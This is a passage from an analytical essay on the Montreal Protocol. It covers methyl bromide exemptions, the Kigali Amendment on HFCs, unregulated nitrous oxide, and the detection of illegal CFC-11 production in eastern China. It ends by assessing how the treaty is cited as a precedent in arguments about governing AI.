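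South Korea, which joined in 1992, is a better test of the trade measures. Its CFC factories supplied 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of switching were also much higher than what it could expect from the Fund. It therefore had good reason to stay out, but it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and its main markets, the United States and Europe, were both in the treaty.

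Korea seems to have joined largely because members threatened to ban goods made with CFCs, even those that did not contain them. Most of Korea's electronics were in this category, but members abandoned the ban the year after Korea joined, without ever enforcing it. The OECD lists other reasons a country like Korea might have had for joining, including public concern about ozone and access to new technology, so even for Korea the threat may not have been the only reason.

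*Why cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) modelled the ratification decisions of many governments, allowing each decision to depend on the others, and rejected free riding as an explanation. Barrett would expect that result if the trade measures had removed the advantage of staying out, and Sunstein would expect it at least for countries that had little to gain from staying out in the first place.

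The treaty did not require developing members to freeze their CFC consumption until 1999, and joining did not reduce their use straight away. Between 1986 and 1994, use of CFCs and halons nearly doubled in China, nearly tripled in India and rose by 15 per cent in Korea. The Fund was meant to make the later cuts affordable. By 1997 the World Bank, one of four agencies that ran the Fund's projects, had a $250 million portfolio that would end the use of more than 50,000 tonnes a year, at about $5 per kilogram of annual use. Payments were slow in the first years, but 46 of the 60 developing countries with approved plans in 1995 had committed to finishing their phase-out before the 2010 deadline. Some factories in eastern China did not comply after the deadline.

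## Methyl bromide, HFCs and nitrous oxide: slower progress on other gases

If the four favourable features explain how quickly members gave up CFCs, gases without some of those features should have been harder to control. The treaty's history allows a rough test, because largely the same governments later dealt with other gases under similar rules. Methyl bromide had few producers, but none of them had a substitute to sell. HFCs hardly harm ozone, so nobody could blame them for an ozone hole. Nitrous oxide comes mostly from farming, and members have never controlled it.

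### Methyl bromide on strawberry and tomato fields

Methyl bromide is a poisonous gas that kills fungi, weeds, insects and roundworms. Growers inject it about two feet into the soil before planting and cover the ground with plastic sheets, but 50 to 95 per cent of it eventually reaches the air, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. Exporters and port authorities also use it on logs, grain and fruit to keep pests from crossing borders.

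The sociologist Brian Gareau compares the history of methyl bromide with that of CFCs in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (2010). He reports that the United States used about 25,000 tonnes of methyl bromide in 1991, almost 40 per cent of the world total. Half of the US amount was used on Florida tomatoes and California strawberries.

Cutting methyl bromide emissions could bring quick results, because the gas lasts less than a year in the air and its bromine destroys ozone efficiently. Parson, whose history Gareau draws on, estimated that under certain conditions each 10 per cent cut could do as much good as bringing the CFC phase-out forward by three years.

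The methyl bromide industry was about as concentrated as the CFC industry. Gareau lists two American producers, two French and one Israeli. One of the French companies, Atochem, had fought the CFC limits. But these companies had no plans to market alternatives to methyl bromide, so they had nothing to gain from a limit.

Unlike the first technology panel, the treaty's methyl bromide committee included producers from the beginning. The producers and many users pressed for a finding that no alternatives existed, and they attacked the committee's 1994 report when it found that some did. The committee's leaders told Parson that this was the obstruction they had expected from CFC producers but never met.

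Members added methyl bromide to the treaty in 1992 but agreed only to freeze it at 1991 levels. American law then required a national phase-out by 2001. In 1995 members set an end date of 2010 for richer countries, and in 1997 they moved it to 2005, with 2015 for developing countries. Congress responded in 1998 by forbidding the EPA to end production before 2005. American growers had objected that they would lose the gas years before their competitors. This was a reasonable complaint, though many of them also wanted to keep using the gas after 2005.

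### The "market disruption" test

The 1997 agreement allowed exemptions for "critical" uses of methyl bromide. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2015) gives the two main conditions. A government applying for an exemption had to determine that losing the gas for that use "would result in a significant market disruption". It also had to find that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative suited to their crops and circumstances.

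For CFCs, members had allowed exemptions only for uses "critical for health, safety or the functioning of society", a test that strawberry growing could hardly have met. The methyl bromide rule also let each government decide what counted as disruption in its own markets. The EPA considered losses to individual growers as well as to the market as a whole, so growers did not have to show that there would be a strawberry shortage to get an exemption.

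According to Vegetable Growers News' *Phase-Out Continues; Critical Use Exemptions Continue* (2007), a technological fix was much harder to find for methyl bromide than for CFCs because the growers used it on living systems. Soils and pests differ from one field to the next, whereas a factory can standardise its water and circuit boards. California also restricted some of the other fumigants because they were poisonous.

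The treaty's committee was not persuaded that this justified exemptions for whole crops. It reported in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95 per cent of uses, and in 2003 that they were viable for all strawberry and tomato growing. The United States relied instead on research from particular sites and on forecasts that some growers would lose sales to competitors elsewhere. Economists at the University of California, Davis, made these forecasts with funding from the California Strawberry Commission.

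The dispute peaked in Nairobi in November 2003, when members refused to approve the American request. Claudia McMurray of the American delegation warned that refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported international agreements. Gareau reads this as a threat to leave the treaty. McMurray did not explicitly threaten that in the quoted words, but delegates almost certainly saw the implication. At a special meeting in March 2004, members approved most of what the United States wanted.

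EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* gives the American requests as percentages of the 1991 baseline of 25,528 tonnes. Converted to tonnes and rounded, they are:

| Year | Requested by the United States (tonnes) | Authorised by members (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,000 | 9,400 |
| 2006 | 8,900 | 8,200 |
| 2007 | 7,400 | 6,600 |
| 2008 | 5,900 | 5,400 |
| 2009 | 5,000 | 4,300 |
| 2010 | 3,400 | 3,200 |
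| 2011 | 2,400 | 2,100 |
| 2012 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 2013 | 640 | 560 |

Over these nine years members authorised about 91 per cent of what the United States requested. Other countries received smaller exemptions. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2004), the Prague decision let the United States produce or import 6,898 tonnes for 2006, and the whole European Community 3,225 tonnes.

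E Magazine's *Strawberry Fields* reported that American consumption had fallen to 7,446 tons in 2003, which made the 10,472 tons allowed for 2005 look like a step backwards. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the treaty's definition of "consumption" excludes gas taken from stockpiles, and growers could fill part of their exemption from stock.

The stockpile is a better reason to doubt that the exemptions had to be so large. American companies held 12,994 tonnes at the end of 2004, more than the treaty's members authorised the United States to use in 2005. The rules allowed new production only if existing stocks were insufficient, but each government judged how much of its stock was "available". The EPA pointed out that it could not force distributors to sell to growers with exemptions. The stockpile had fallen to 158 tonnes by the end of 2014.

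### When the exemptions ended

The last American exemption for strawberry fields covered 2016, and the United States requested nothing for fields in 2017. Members capped new supply for all American critical uses in 2016, which were strawberry fields and curing ham, at 235 tonnes, less than 1 per cent of the baseline. *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), by the treaty's technology panel (TEAP), shows that worldwide requests fell from 18,700 tonnes for 2005 to 2.85 tonnes for 2025. The remaining request was for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada.

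These figures leave out quarantine and pre-shipment treatments, which the treaty exempts without limit. Some of these treatments take place in fields. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation (2024) reports that field fumigation in the state used about 2.7 million pounds of methyl bromide in 2015, or roughly 1,200 tonnes. That is more than the 745 tonnes TEAP gives for all critical-use exemptions worldwide that year, so much of it must have come under the quarantine exemption. The department says most field fumigation stopped at the end of 2016, but some could continue under that exemption.

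Quarantine and pre-shipment use is now far larger than critical use was in its last years. TEAP (2025) reported that this use rose by about 25 per cent in 2024, to around 10,000 tonnes, and that methyl bromide emissions were no longer declining. The panel says alternatives are available for most pre-shipment treatments, which make up about a third of the total.

### What happened to the growers

Phasing out methyl bromide did not cause the disruption that was feared. *Moving away from methyl bromide*, which compared the predictions with what happened, found that California's strawberry yields, acreage, exports and revenue rose while its allocations of the gas fell. UC Santa Cruz puts the state's strawberry sales at $2.5 billion in 2014, when US critical uses of the gas were under 2 per cent of the 1991 baseline. Jehn concludes that methyl bromide was relatively easy to replace.

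Growers' success in giving up methyl bromide does not prove that they could have stopped in 2005 without losses, because they phased it out gradually, over more than a decade after that original deadline. *Retrospective evaluation of costs associated with methyl bromide critical use exemptions* (2015) compared the EPA's forecasts for 2006 to 2010 with later evidence. It found that workable alternatives had apparently arrived sooner, and reduced yields less, than the EPA assumed, but that new plant diseases slowed the change. California approved one promising substitute, methyl iodide, in 2010, but its maker withdrew it in 2012 after protests about its toxicity.

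Gareau argues that the CFC phase-out succeeded because it was a "best-case scenario" for the large producers, and that the methyl bromide phase-out was slower because powerful countries saw no economic gain in it. The comparison is useful because the two cases had much else in common, including the treaty, most of its members and a similar number of producers. He also blames the wording of the methyl bromide exemption, which he thinks replaced concern for society with concern for individual growers' market share.

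The CFC-113 case counts against the first half of that argument. Electronics companies stopped cleaning circuit boards even though this left solvent makers with nothing to sell, so producers' profits cannot be essential to a phase-out. The users may have mattered more. Electronics companies employed thousands of engineers and often saved money by changing, while a strawberry grower who tried a new fumigant risked a year's crop.

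### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

HFCs became a problem because they replaced CFCs. A kilogram of HFC-134a warms the climate about as much as 1,400 kilograms of carbon dioxide over a century. In 2009 two island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, proposed controlling HFCs under the ozone treaty, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon followed with a similar proposal.

India, China, Brazil and several Gulf states resisted controlling HFCs under the ozone treaty for years. They argued that gases harmless to ozone belonged in the climate talks, where richer countries had accepted most of the obligations. India also worried about paying for patented replacements, and the Gulf states doubted that the new refrigerants would work well in extreme heat. The legal objection had some merit, but the ozone treaty had created much of the market for HFCs and already had experts and factory data on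 refrigerants.

Opposition weakened after Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in June 2013 to work together on HFCs. India submitted its own proposal in 2015, and members adopted the Kigali Amendment in Rwanda in October 2016. It sets different schedules for three groups of countries, with each gas weighted by its warming effect:

| Countries | Baseline years | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
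| Most richer members | 2011–2013 | 10 per cent cut in 2019 | 85 per cent cut in 2036 |
| China, Brazil and most developing countries | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 80 per cent cut in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, the Gulf states and a few others | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 85 per cent cut in 2047 |

The amendment took effect in 2019. China and India ratified it in 2021 and the United States in 2022, after a Senate vote of 69 to 27. By 2025 more than 160 of the treaty's 198 parties had joined. The 2022 scientific assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

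Much of that benefit is still only projected. In 2026 most richer members have to keep their HFC use 40 per cent below their baseline, while China's group only has to stay within its baseline. India's group has no limit yet, and 2026 is the last of its baseline years, so using more HFCs now would raise its later allowance. Critics of the methyl bromide rules raised the same problem with the baseline for developing countries, which was their average use from 1995 to 1998.

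Members also disagree more about funding than about the aim. IISD reports that a central subject of their July 2026 meeting was how much money the Multilateral Fund would need for 2027 to 2029. Monitoring is also incomplete. TEAP (2026) lists a report, due in September 2026, on emissions of HFC-23, an exceptionally strong greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product of making a common refrigerant.

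The critics' explanation does not fit HFCs especially well. Well before 2016, Honeywell and Chemours (the company that took over DuPont's refrigerant business) sold patented replacements and supported the amendment, and cheap natural refrigerants such as propane worked in some equipment. Producer support and substitutes were arguably better established than they had been for CFCs in 1987. Agreement still took seven years, mainly because the countries that expected to need the most new air conditioners did not want to pay for a problem that others had largely caused.

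### Nitrous oxide

Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, stays in the air for more than a century. Soil bacteria produce it naturally, and they produce much more when farmers add nitrogen fertiliser or manure. Farming accounts for roughly three-quarters of the emissions that people cause. In the stratosphere some of the gas turns into nitric oxide (NO), which destroys ozone in a cycle like chlorine's:

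NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

In 2009 the atmospheric chemist A. R. Ravishankara and two colleagues calculated in *Science* that nitrous oxide had become the human emission that does the most damage to the ozone layer, and that it would probably remain so throughout the century. Kilogram for kilogram, it does only about 1.7 per cent as much harm as CFC-11, but people release around 10 million tonnes a year, equivalent to roughly 170,000 tonnes of CFC-11. That is nearly half the amount of CFCs and halons the United States used in 1986, weighted the same way.

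The Montreal Protocol does not limit nitrous oxide. The Vienna Convention listed it in 1985 as a gas that might affect ozone, so members could probably add it to the protocol by amendment. Countries count it in their climate targets, but those targets rarely require a specific cut in nitrous oxide.

Jehn attributes the omission of nitrous oxide to the farm lobby, and the methyl bromide dispute makes that plausible. Nitrous oxide is also harder to monitor than CFCs, for which factory and customs records were enough. Emissions from a field depend on rainfall, soil and the timing of fertiliser, and there are hundreds of millions of farms. Farmers can waste less fertiliser, sometimes at a profit, but no substitute would let them stop adding nitrogen to crops altogether.

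Factories that make adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, are an exception. There are few of them, and equipment that destroys most of their nitrous oxide is fairly cheap. Several large producers, including DuPont, installed it in the 1990s without an ozone rule requiring it. Members could have regulated the remaining factories without regulating farms, but they have not, so having few producers and a cheap remedy evidently does not guarantee that governments will act.

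### Comparing the four gases

| | CFCs | Methyl bromide | HFCs | Nitrous oxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes, but many growers used it | Fairly few | No, except in industry |
| Cheap substitutes | Uncertain in 1987, later found for most uses | For many uses, with differences between fields | For some uses, with others costing more | None for fertiliser, though farmers can use less |
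| Leading producer in favour of controls | DuPont, for limits from 1986 and a phase-out from 1988 | No | Yes | No |
| Measurable damage | Yes, above all the ozone hole | Total ozone loss, with large natural sources of the gas | Concentrations, but no separately visible harm | Concentrations, but only gradual ozone loss |
| Outcome | Richer members ended production for most uses by 1996, developing countries by 2010 | Field exemptions in the United States until 2016, with quarantine use still unlimited | Cuts from 2019, with final limits between 2036 and 2047 | No treaty limit |

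The table broadly supports the critics. Members dealt fastest with CFCs, which had the most favourable features by 1990, and have done nothing about nitrous oxide, which has the fewest. If members had dealt with methyl bromide and nitrous oxide as easily as they did with CFCs, it would be hard to argue that the features mattered much.

But four gases are too few to show which feature caused success. If each feature adds a fixed amount to a starting chance of success, there are five unknown numbers and only four cases to estimate them from, so many different combinations would fit equally well. The features also tend to occur together. A producer with a substitute to sell is more likely to be supportive, and methyl bromide lacked both a supportive producer and an easy substitute.

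The cases also differed in other ways. The United States pushed for controls on CFCs but resisted them for methyl bromide. Developing countries were minor users of CFCs in 1987 but had a large share of the HFC market by 2016. The methyl bromide exemption was looser than the CFC one, but this comparison can't show how much of the delay came from the wording and how much from the growers' influence, because that influence helped shape the wording.

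The cases are also not independent. HFCs came into wide use because of the limits on CFCs, and the Kigali Amendment relied on a fund, expert panels and habits of negotiation that members had built up over nearly thirty years. Without that history, agreement on HFCs might have taken much longer or failed.

Defenders of the treaty can reply that it eventually dealt with two of the three harder gases, methyl bromide and HFCs. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks international rules work only when all four features are present. Methyl bromide makers never came to support the controls, yet critical uses have almost disappeared. Members agreed to deep cuts in HFCs without an ozone hole to alarm them.

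The delay was still long. Richer members ended most CFC production within nine years of signing the treaty, whereas American strawberry growers used methyl bromide under exemptions until 24 years after members listed it. The last group of countries will not reach its final HFC limit until 2047, and the amendment will still allow them to use 15 per cent of their baseline after that.

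## Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China, 2012 to 2019

Developing countries had to end CFC production by 2010, and according to the figures governments reported, they did. Within about three years, somebody had apparently started making CFC-11 again. Inspectors later found small workshops, hidden behind other businesses, making CFC-11 and selling it to foam makers in many provinces of China. Production on this scale was much harder to spot than cheating in the 1980s, when an accounting firm could add up the industry's output.

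### A fall that should have speeded up

By 2010 most of the CFC-11 still in use was trapped in insulating foam, a reservoir scientists call the "bank", which leaks slowly for decades. With no new production the bank shrinks, so the concentration in the air should fall faster and faster. Forecasters expected the rate of decline to rise by a factor of 1.5 to 2 after 2002. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the rate stayed at about 2.1 parts per trillion a year until 2012 and then dropped. Between mid-2015 and mid-2017 it was only 1.0 part per trillion a year.

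We can calculate emissions from these readings by rearranging the earlier stock equation for CFCs to E = ΔS + S/τ, where ΔS is the yearly change in the stock. In 2016 the air contained about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11, or roughly 5.3 million tonnes. With the 57.5-year lifetime the team used, natural processes were destroying about 92,000 tonnes a year. But the stock was shrinking by only about 23,000 tonnes a year, so roughly 69,000 tonnes a year must have been entering the air.

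Using its own model, the team estimated CFC-11 emissions at 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, up from 54,000 for 2002 to 2012. The increase was 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000, or about 25 per cent. Emissions had peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s.

CFC-11 could also have declined more slowly because weaker winds were carrying less of it up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks it down. The team tested this with three-dimensional models that followed the recorded weather, and found that changes in the winds could account for at most half of the apparent increase in emissions.

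Two other observations suggested a new source. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50 per cent, which models reproduced only when emissions rose. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, two gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts, had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009. CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012.

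Montzka and his colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it. Old foam could have explained the emissions only if the share of the bank escaping each year had doubled in 15 years. Demolishing insulated buildings does release CFC-11, but the effect should have appeared first in richer countries, which used most of the gas in the 1970s, and American emissions had fallen between 2008 and 2014.

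### Following the plumes to Shandong and Hebei

The global readings showed that emissions had risen, but Mauna Loa is too far from Asia for scientists to trace them to a province from its readings. They needed stations close enough to catch polluted air before it mixed with the rest of the atmosphere, and had two, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, both recorded spikes of CFC-11 when plumes passed overhead, and the spikes grew after 2012. Readings from stations in Europe, North America and Australia were consistent with falling emissions nearby.

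Matthew Rigby, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues published the analysis in *Nature* in May 2019. Their method divides the map into areas and uses weather records to calculate how much a tonne of gas from each area would have raised each reading at a station. In simplified form:

reading = background + h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + h₃x₃ + …

Here x₁ is the unknown emission from the first area, and h₁ is the effect of one tonne from that area on that reading. The h values change with the wind from one reading to the next, and years of readings give a very large number of such equations. A computer then searches for the emissions that fit them best. The answer is never exact, because the weather model has errors and different maps of emissions can fit almost equally well. If the wind rarely blows from an area to a station, the station's readings give very little information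 about that area's emissions.

Rigby's team found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. The researchers' account in Dialogue Earth places the increase mainly in Shandong, Hebei and surrounding provinces. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature’s 18 February 2021* (2021), which uses updated data, gives the same increase, with an uncertainty of 4,000 tonnes either way.

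The increase from eastern China made up at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions. Some of the rest may have come from other parts of China, since the two monitoring stations detect little of what is emitted in the west and south of the country, and some may have come from elsewhere. Nobody has identified those sources, because too few stations are in the right places.

### Foam makers and hidden workshops

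In July 2018, less than two months after the first paper, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, published evidence that Chinese companies were using CFC-11 to make rigid polyurethane foam for insulating buildings. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) named eighteen companies in ten provinces, whose executives had described the practice as common across the industry. EIA calculated that use on this scale could explain most of the extra emissions.

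EIA told the treaty's members that it had surveyed 21 companies, while the trade magazine Global Insulation reported that it had contacted 25. By either count, most admitted using CFC-11, though EIA may well have begun with companies it already suspected. EIA's *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* reports that laboratory tests later found the gas in foam samples from companies EIA had investigated, which supports the admissions.

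Chinese inspectors found much less. According to an embassy letter reported by Dialogue Earth, officials had investigated 19 foam makers, found CFC-11 at one and were still looking into six. China then ran a national campaign, which it described to the treaty's members in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Between August and October 2018, officials inspected 1,172 companies and tested products from 394. They fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan (about $200,000) for using CFC-11.

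Six of 394 companies is 1.5 per cent, whereas EIA had found CFC-11 at more than 70 per cent of the companies it approached. Part of the gap probably arose because the campaign began after EIA's report had made headlines. According to Space Daily, company managers had also told EIA that inspections were rare and that evidence was easy to hide. The true share of foam makers using CFC-11 was presumably between the two figures, but neither source is good enough to establish where.

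The authorities also reported three illegal CFC-11 plants:

| Location and date | Hidden in or behind | CFC-11 found (tonnes) | Carbon tetrachloride found (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dandong, Liaoning, July 2018 | A seafood workshop | None reported | 145 |
| Mengzhou, Henan, July 2018 | An idle plant belonging to a machining company | 29.9 | 32.6 |
| Bo'ai, Henan, May 2019 | An idle workshop belonging to a resin maker | 13 | About 70 |

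Carbon tetrachloride is the raw material for CFC-11, and a tonne of it makes at most about 0.9 tonnes of CFC-11. Everything inspectors found at the three sites would therefore have come to roughly 260 tonnes of CFC-11, less than 4 per cent of one year's rise in emissions from eastern China. The three workshops could have produced far more than that, because a workshop can go through its stock many times a year, but it still seems unlikely that they were the only ones.

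China's most promising measure was to control carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Only 16 plants in the country produced it, as a by-product of making other chemicals, whereas CFC-11 production was no longer limited to a few producers. From June 2019 the environment ministry kept inspectors at the 16 plants in two-week shifts, and from 2020 it required automatic monitoring of their output.

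According to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, the ministry disputed the 2019 findings but agreed to raise penalties and build its own network of monitoring stations. It planned to start taking measurements in 2022.

### Emissions fall again

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, found that emissions had dropped by 18,000 tonnes in a single year, give or take 6,000. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 stopped rising and falling with the other industrial gases. A companion study in the same issue of *Nature* re-examined the Korean and Japanese readings and found a matching drop in eastern China. NOAA's factsheet gives these estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year:

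| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world figure to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Scientists know the change in global CFC-11 emissions between years better than the level in any one year, because much of the uncertainty comes from the lifetime of CFC-11, and an error there would shift every year's estimate in the same direction. The fall in emissions is therefore clearer than the uncertainty in each year's figure suggests. It also came before the pandemic, which did not reduce economic activity until January 2020.

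Montzka and his colleagues think that stricter enforcement after 2017, in China and elsewhere, probably caused the decline. The timing only partly supports this. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, which also escape when factories make CFC-11, fell in eastern China one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, so production was probably declining during 2017 and 2018. Some of that decline may have come before the first paper appeared in May 2018. The inspectors at the carbon tetrachloride plants arrived too late to have started the decline, though they may have helped to prevent a revival.

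Some producers may have heard that scientists were investigating, since Montzka had presented the puzzle at conferences in 2016. Chinese officials had also been prosecuting illegal producers. China Daily reported 24 cases of people illegally making ozone-depleting substances between 2010 and mid-2018.

Most of the CFC-11 used in foam stays there at first, so Montzka and his colleagues estimate that production was well above the rise in emissions, at between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. By 2020 this had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank of CFC-11 held in foam, which will go on leaking even though emissions have fallen. The range is wide because nobody knows how much gas escaped during manufacture.

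If production stays low, the damage to the ozone layer should be small. The team expects the episode to add at most 60 parts per trillion of chlorine to the atmosphere, less than 2.5 per cent of the total. If emissions had continued at their 2002–2016 average, the extra chlorine would have reached about 300 parts per trillion by 2100.

### What air sampling can and cannot catch

Several properties of CFC-11 made the violation detectable. The gas is long-lived and well mixed, so 13 remote stations are enough to track the world total. It has almost no natural source, unlike methyl bromide or nitrous oxide, so scientists mainly had to allow for leaks from old products. Instruments are also precise enough to detect a change of one part per trillion a year.

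Most importantly, the measurements did not require anyone's consent. Scientists could detect emissions from a secret factory in Shandong from an island in Japan, without entering China, finding an informant or relying on honest production reports. Verifying limits on AI development would require a signal other than gas in the atmosphere.

However, the method was slow. Emissions began to rise around 2013, but the first paper came out in 2018 and the study that traced the emissions to eastern China came out in 2019. Some delay is unavoidable, because natural changes in the winds can look like a rise in emissions for several years. More stations near industrial regions would shorten the delay.

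Rigby's team had stations in eastern Asia, Europe, North America and Australia, which left most of Africa, South America and southern Asia largely out of range. A new source there would still slow the global decline in CFC-11, but scientists would have trouble locating it. An article in The Conversation (2019) about the study called for a larger network for this reason, and the treaty's members have since taken steps to expand coverage.

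Air samples also measure emissions, but the treaty limits production. A factory that broke the treaty's limits but sealed all its CFC-11 into foam would add almost nothing to the air for years. EIA (2021) complained that the exact scale of the emissions and the size of the bank were still unknown three years after the discovery.

### Emissions the treaty allows

Feedstocks, the chemicals that factories convert into other products, pose a different problem. Scientists can detect the emissions, but the treaty does not forbid them. The exemption seemed harmless when governments wrote it. Luke Western, who co-led the 2026 study of feedstock emissions, explained in OKDiario's *Un vacío legal retrasa la recuperación de la capa de ozono* that companies would lose profits by letting their raw materials escape. Governments also expected feedstock use to decline.

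Both assumptions were wrong. According to Down To Earth, reported use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes, not the assumed 0.5 per cent. Multiplying the two increases gives emissions about 19 times as high as they would be with use at its 2000 level and leakage at 0.5 per cent.

Trends der Zukunft's *Die stille Ausnahme* attributes the growth to newer refrigerants and to fluorine-based plastics, including one used in electric car batteries. Some of the demand therefore comes from replacing the chemicals that replaced CFCs. *Die stille Ausnahme* traces much of the leakage to Asia, above all China.

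The 2026 study projects recovery in 2073 if leaks stay at 3.6 per cent, 2066 if they fall to the 0.5 per cent that governments originally assumed, and 2065 if they stop.

The feedstock exemption also made the CFC-11 violation easier. Chemical plants could legally produce carbon tetrachloride as a feedstock, and the hidden workshops needed it to make CFC-11. Until China tightened its controls, illegal producers only had to divert some of the large legal supply.

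### Good enforcement or an easy pollutant

Montzka called the episode "a major test" that the treaty "appears to have passed", according to CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado. On this reading, scientists detected a violation, members put pressure on China, and emissions fell. A sceptic would say the treaty passed the test because CFC-11 is unusually easy to trace.

China's own record before 2018 is the best evidence for the sceptics. From 2010 to mid-2018, Chinese authorities dealt with 14 cases involving CFC-11 and seized 84 tonnes, while emissions from the east of the country rose by thousands of tonnes a year. Ordinary policing missed most of the illegal production. The treaty's reporting system detected none of it, because it relied on governments to declare their own production. Without the air measurements, EIA would have had little reason to start calling foam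 makers.

Feedstock emissions are the best evidence that ease of tracing is not enough to stop emissions. The same network of stations measures them, but they continue because members have not agreed to limit them. Detection led to action on CFC-11 because it was already clearly banned and a government was willing to enforce the ban.

China also had little reason to protect the offenders, which were small workshops making a banned chemical. The embarrassment of sheltering them would have done the government more harm than closing them down. The American government, by contrast, had sided with its growers over methyl bromide. If the CFC-11 had come from a large state company making something China considered essential, the stations in Korea and Japan would still have detected the plumes, but emissions might not have fallen so quickly.

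## Citing the treaty for AI: what one chosen success can show

People who cite the Montreal Protocol in arguments about AI make three kinds of claim. An existence claim is that governments can jointly give up a profitable technology, because they have done it before. A forecast claim is that the ozone success is a reason to expect cooperation on AI. A design claim is that some parts of the treaty, such as the trade measures or the Multilateral Fund, are worth copying. Each claim needs different evidence, but speakers often switch between them in the same conversation.

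### Who cites the treaty, and for what

*Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021) is a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale risks. It introduced the winners of that year's Future of Life Award, which pays $50,000 each to people who took exceptional measures to safeguard humanity's future. The winners were Susan Solomon, the atmospheric chemist who helped to explain the ozone hole; Andersen, of the technology panel; and Farman, who had died in 2013. Earlier awards went to two Soviet officers who helped to avert nuclear war, a campaigner for the ban on biological weapons, and two leaders of the effort to eradicate smallpox.

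The institute advertised the episode as offering lessons for climate change and other global catastrophic risks. This is a mild use of the treaty, close to claiming only that such efforts can succeed. But awards for averting disasters go only to successful efforts, so a list of winners cannot show how often such efforts work.

Your Undivided Attention's 2025 *The Crisis That United Humanity* explicitly connects the treaty to AI. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that criticises the technology industry, interviewed Solomon. Harris made an existence claim when he said he hoped the episode would break the "spell" of inevitability around AI, and a design claim when he called the story "kind of a blueprint". One of the hosts later said that if people could manage this for ozone, they should be able to do something about other technologies,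 which is close to a forecast.

Raskin made a more careful forecast near the end. He suggested that if the Chinese government became convinced that very powerful AI was uncontrollable, it might ban such systems at home, and other countries could then agree to the same limits without fearing that China would overtake them. He said he did not know how believable this was, but it seemed more believable than any other path he could see.

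Solomon was more cautious than her hosts. She attributed the ozone success to a problem that was personal (people feared cancer), perceptible and open to practical solutions. She doubted anything would have happened if American consumers had not turned away from CFC spray cans. She thought that AI companies will behave differently from the CFC makers because they expect to earn enormous amounts of money, and that most people do not understand AI well enough to demand a change.

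Her emphasis on public demand does not fit the treaty's whole history, as she acknowledged when discussing the Kigali Amendment on HFCs. She thought there had been almost no popular demand for the amendment, but industry and environmental groups both wanted it, and the US Senate ratified it. Public pressure may matter more for starting an agreement than for extending one.

In its description of the episode, the Center for Humane Technology (2025) incorrectly wrote that representatives of all 198 UN member nations met in Montreal two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. The UN had 159 members in 1987 and has 193 today; 198 is the current number of parties to the treaty. A correction on the same page changes Harris's figure of 190 signatories to 198, which is further from the truth. Solomon had correctly told the hosts that about 25 countries joined at first.

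A much smaller group of governments, including those of most of the big producers, made the first agreement, and it took until 2009 for every UN member to join. The mistaken belief that 198 governments had to agree before anything could happen makes the achievement look both greater and harder to repeat, and it makes an AI treaty look nearly hopeless.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) used the treaty to support a much more ambitious plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that could outperform people at most economically valuable work. The paper proposed that one international laboratory have a monopoly on developing the most advanced AI, and that its member countries ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power. Its conclusion cited three precedents: the phase-out of CFCs, the secrecy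 of the wartime Manhattan Project, and an intellectual-property agreement that gave developing countries access to medicines.

The phase-out of CFCs is a precedent for countries restricting a dangerous technology together, but not for the institution that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, because the treaty left refrigerant production to competing companies instead of giving anyone a monopoly. They also wrote that the world had moved to the safer HFCs, though most former uses of CFCs did not switch to HFCs. The comparison would also require a safer kind of AI as a counterpart to HFCs, and they conceded that there was not yet substantial evidence for one.

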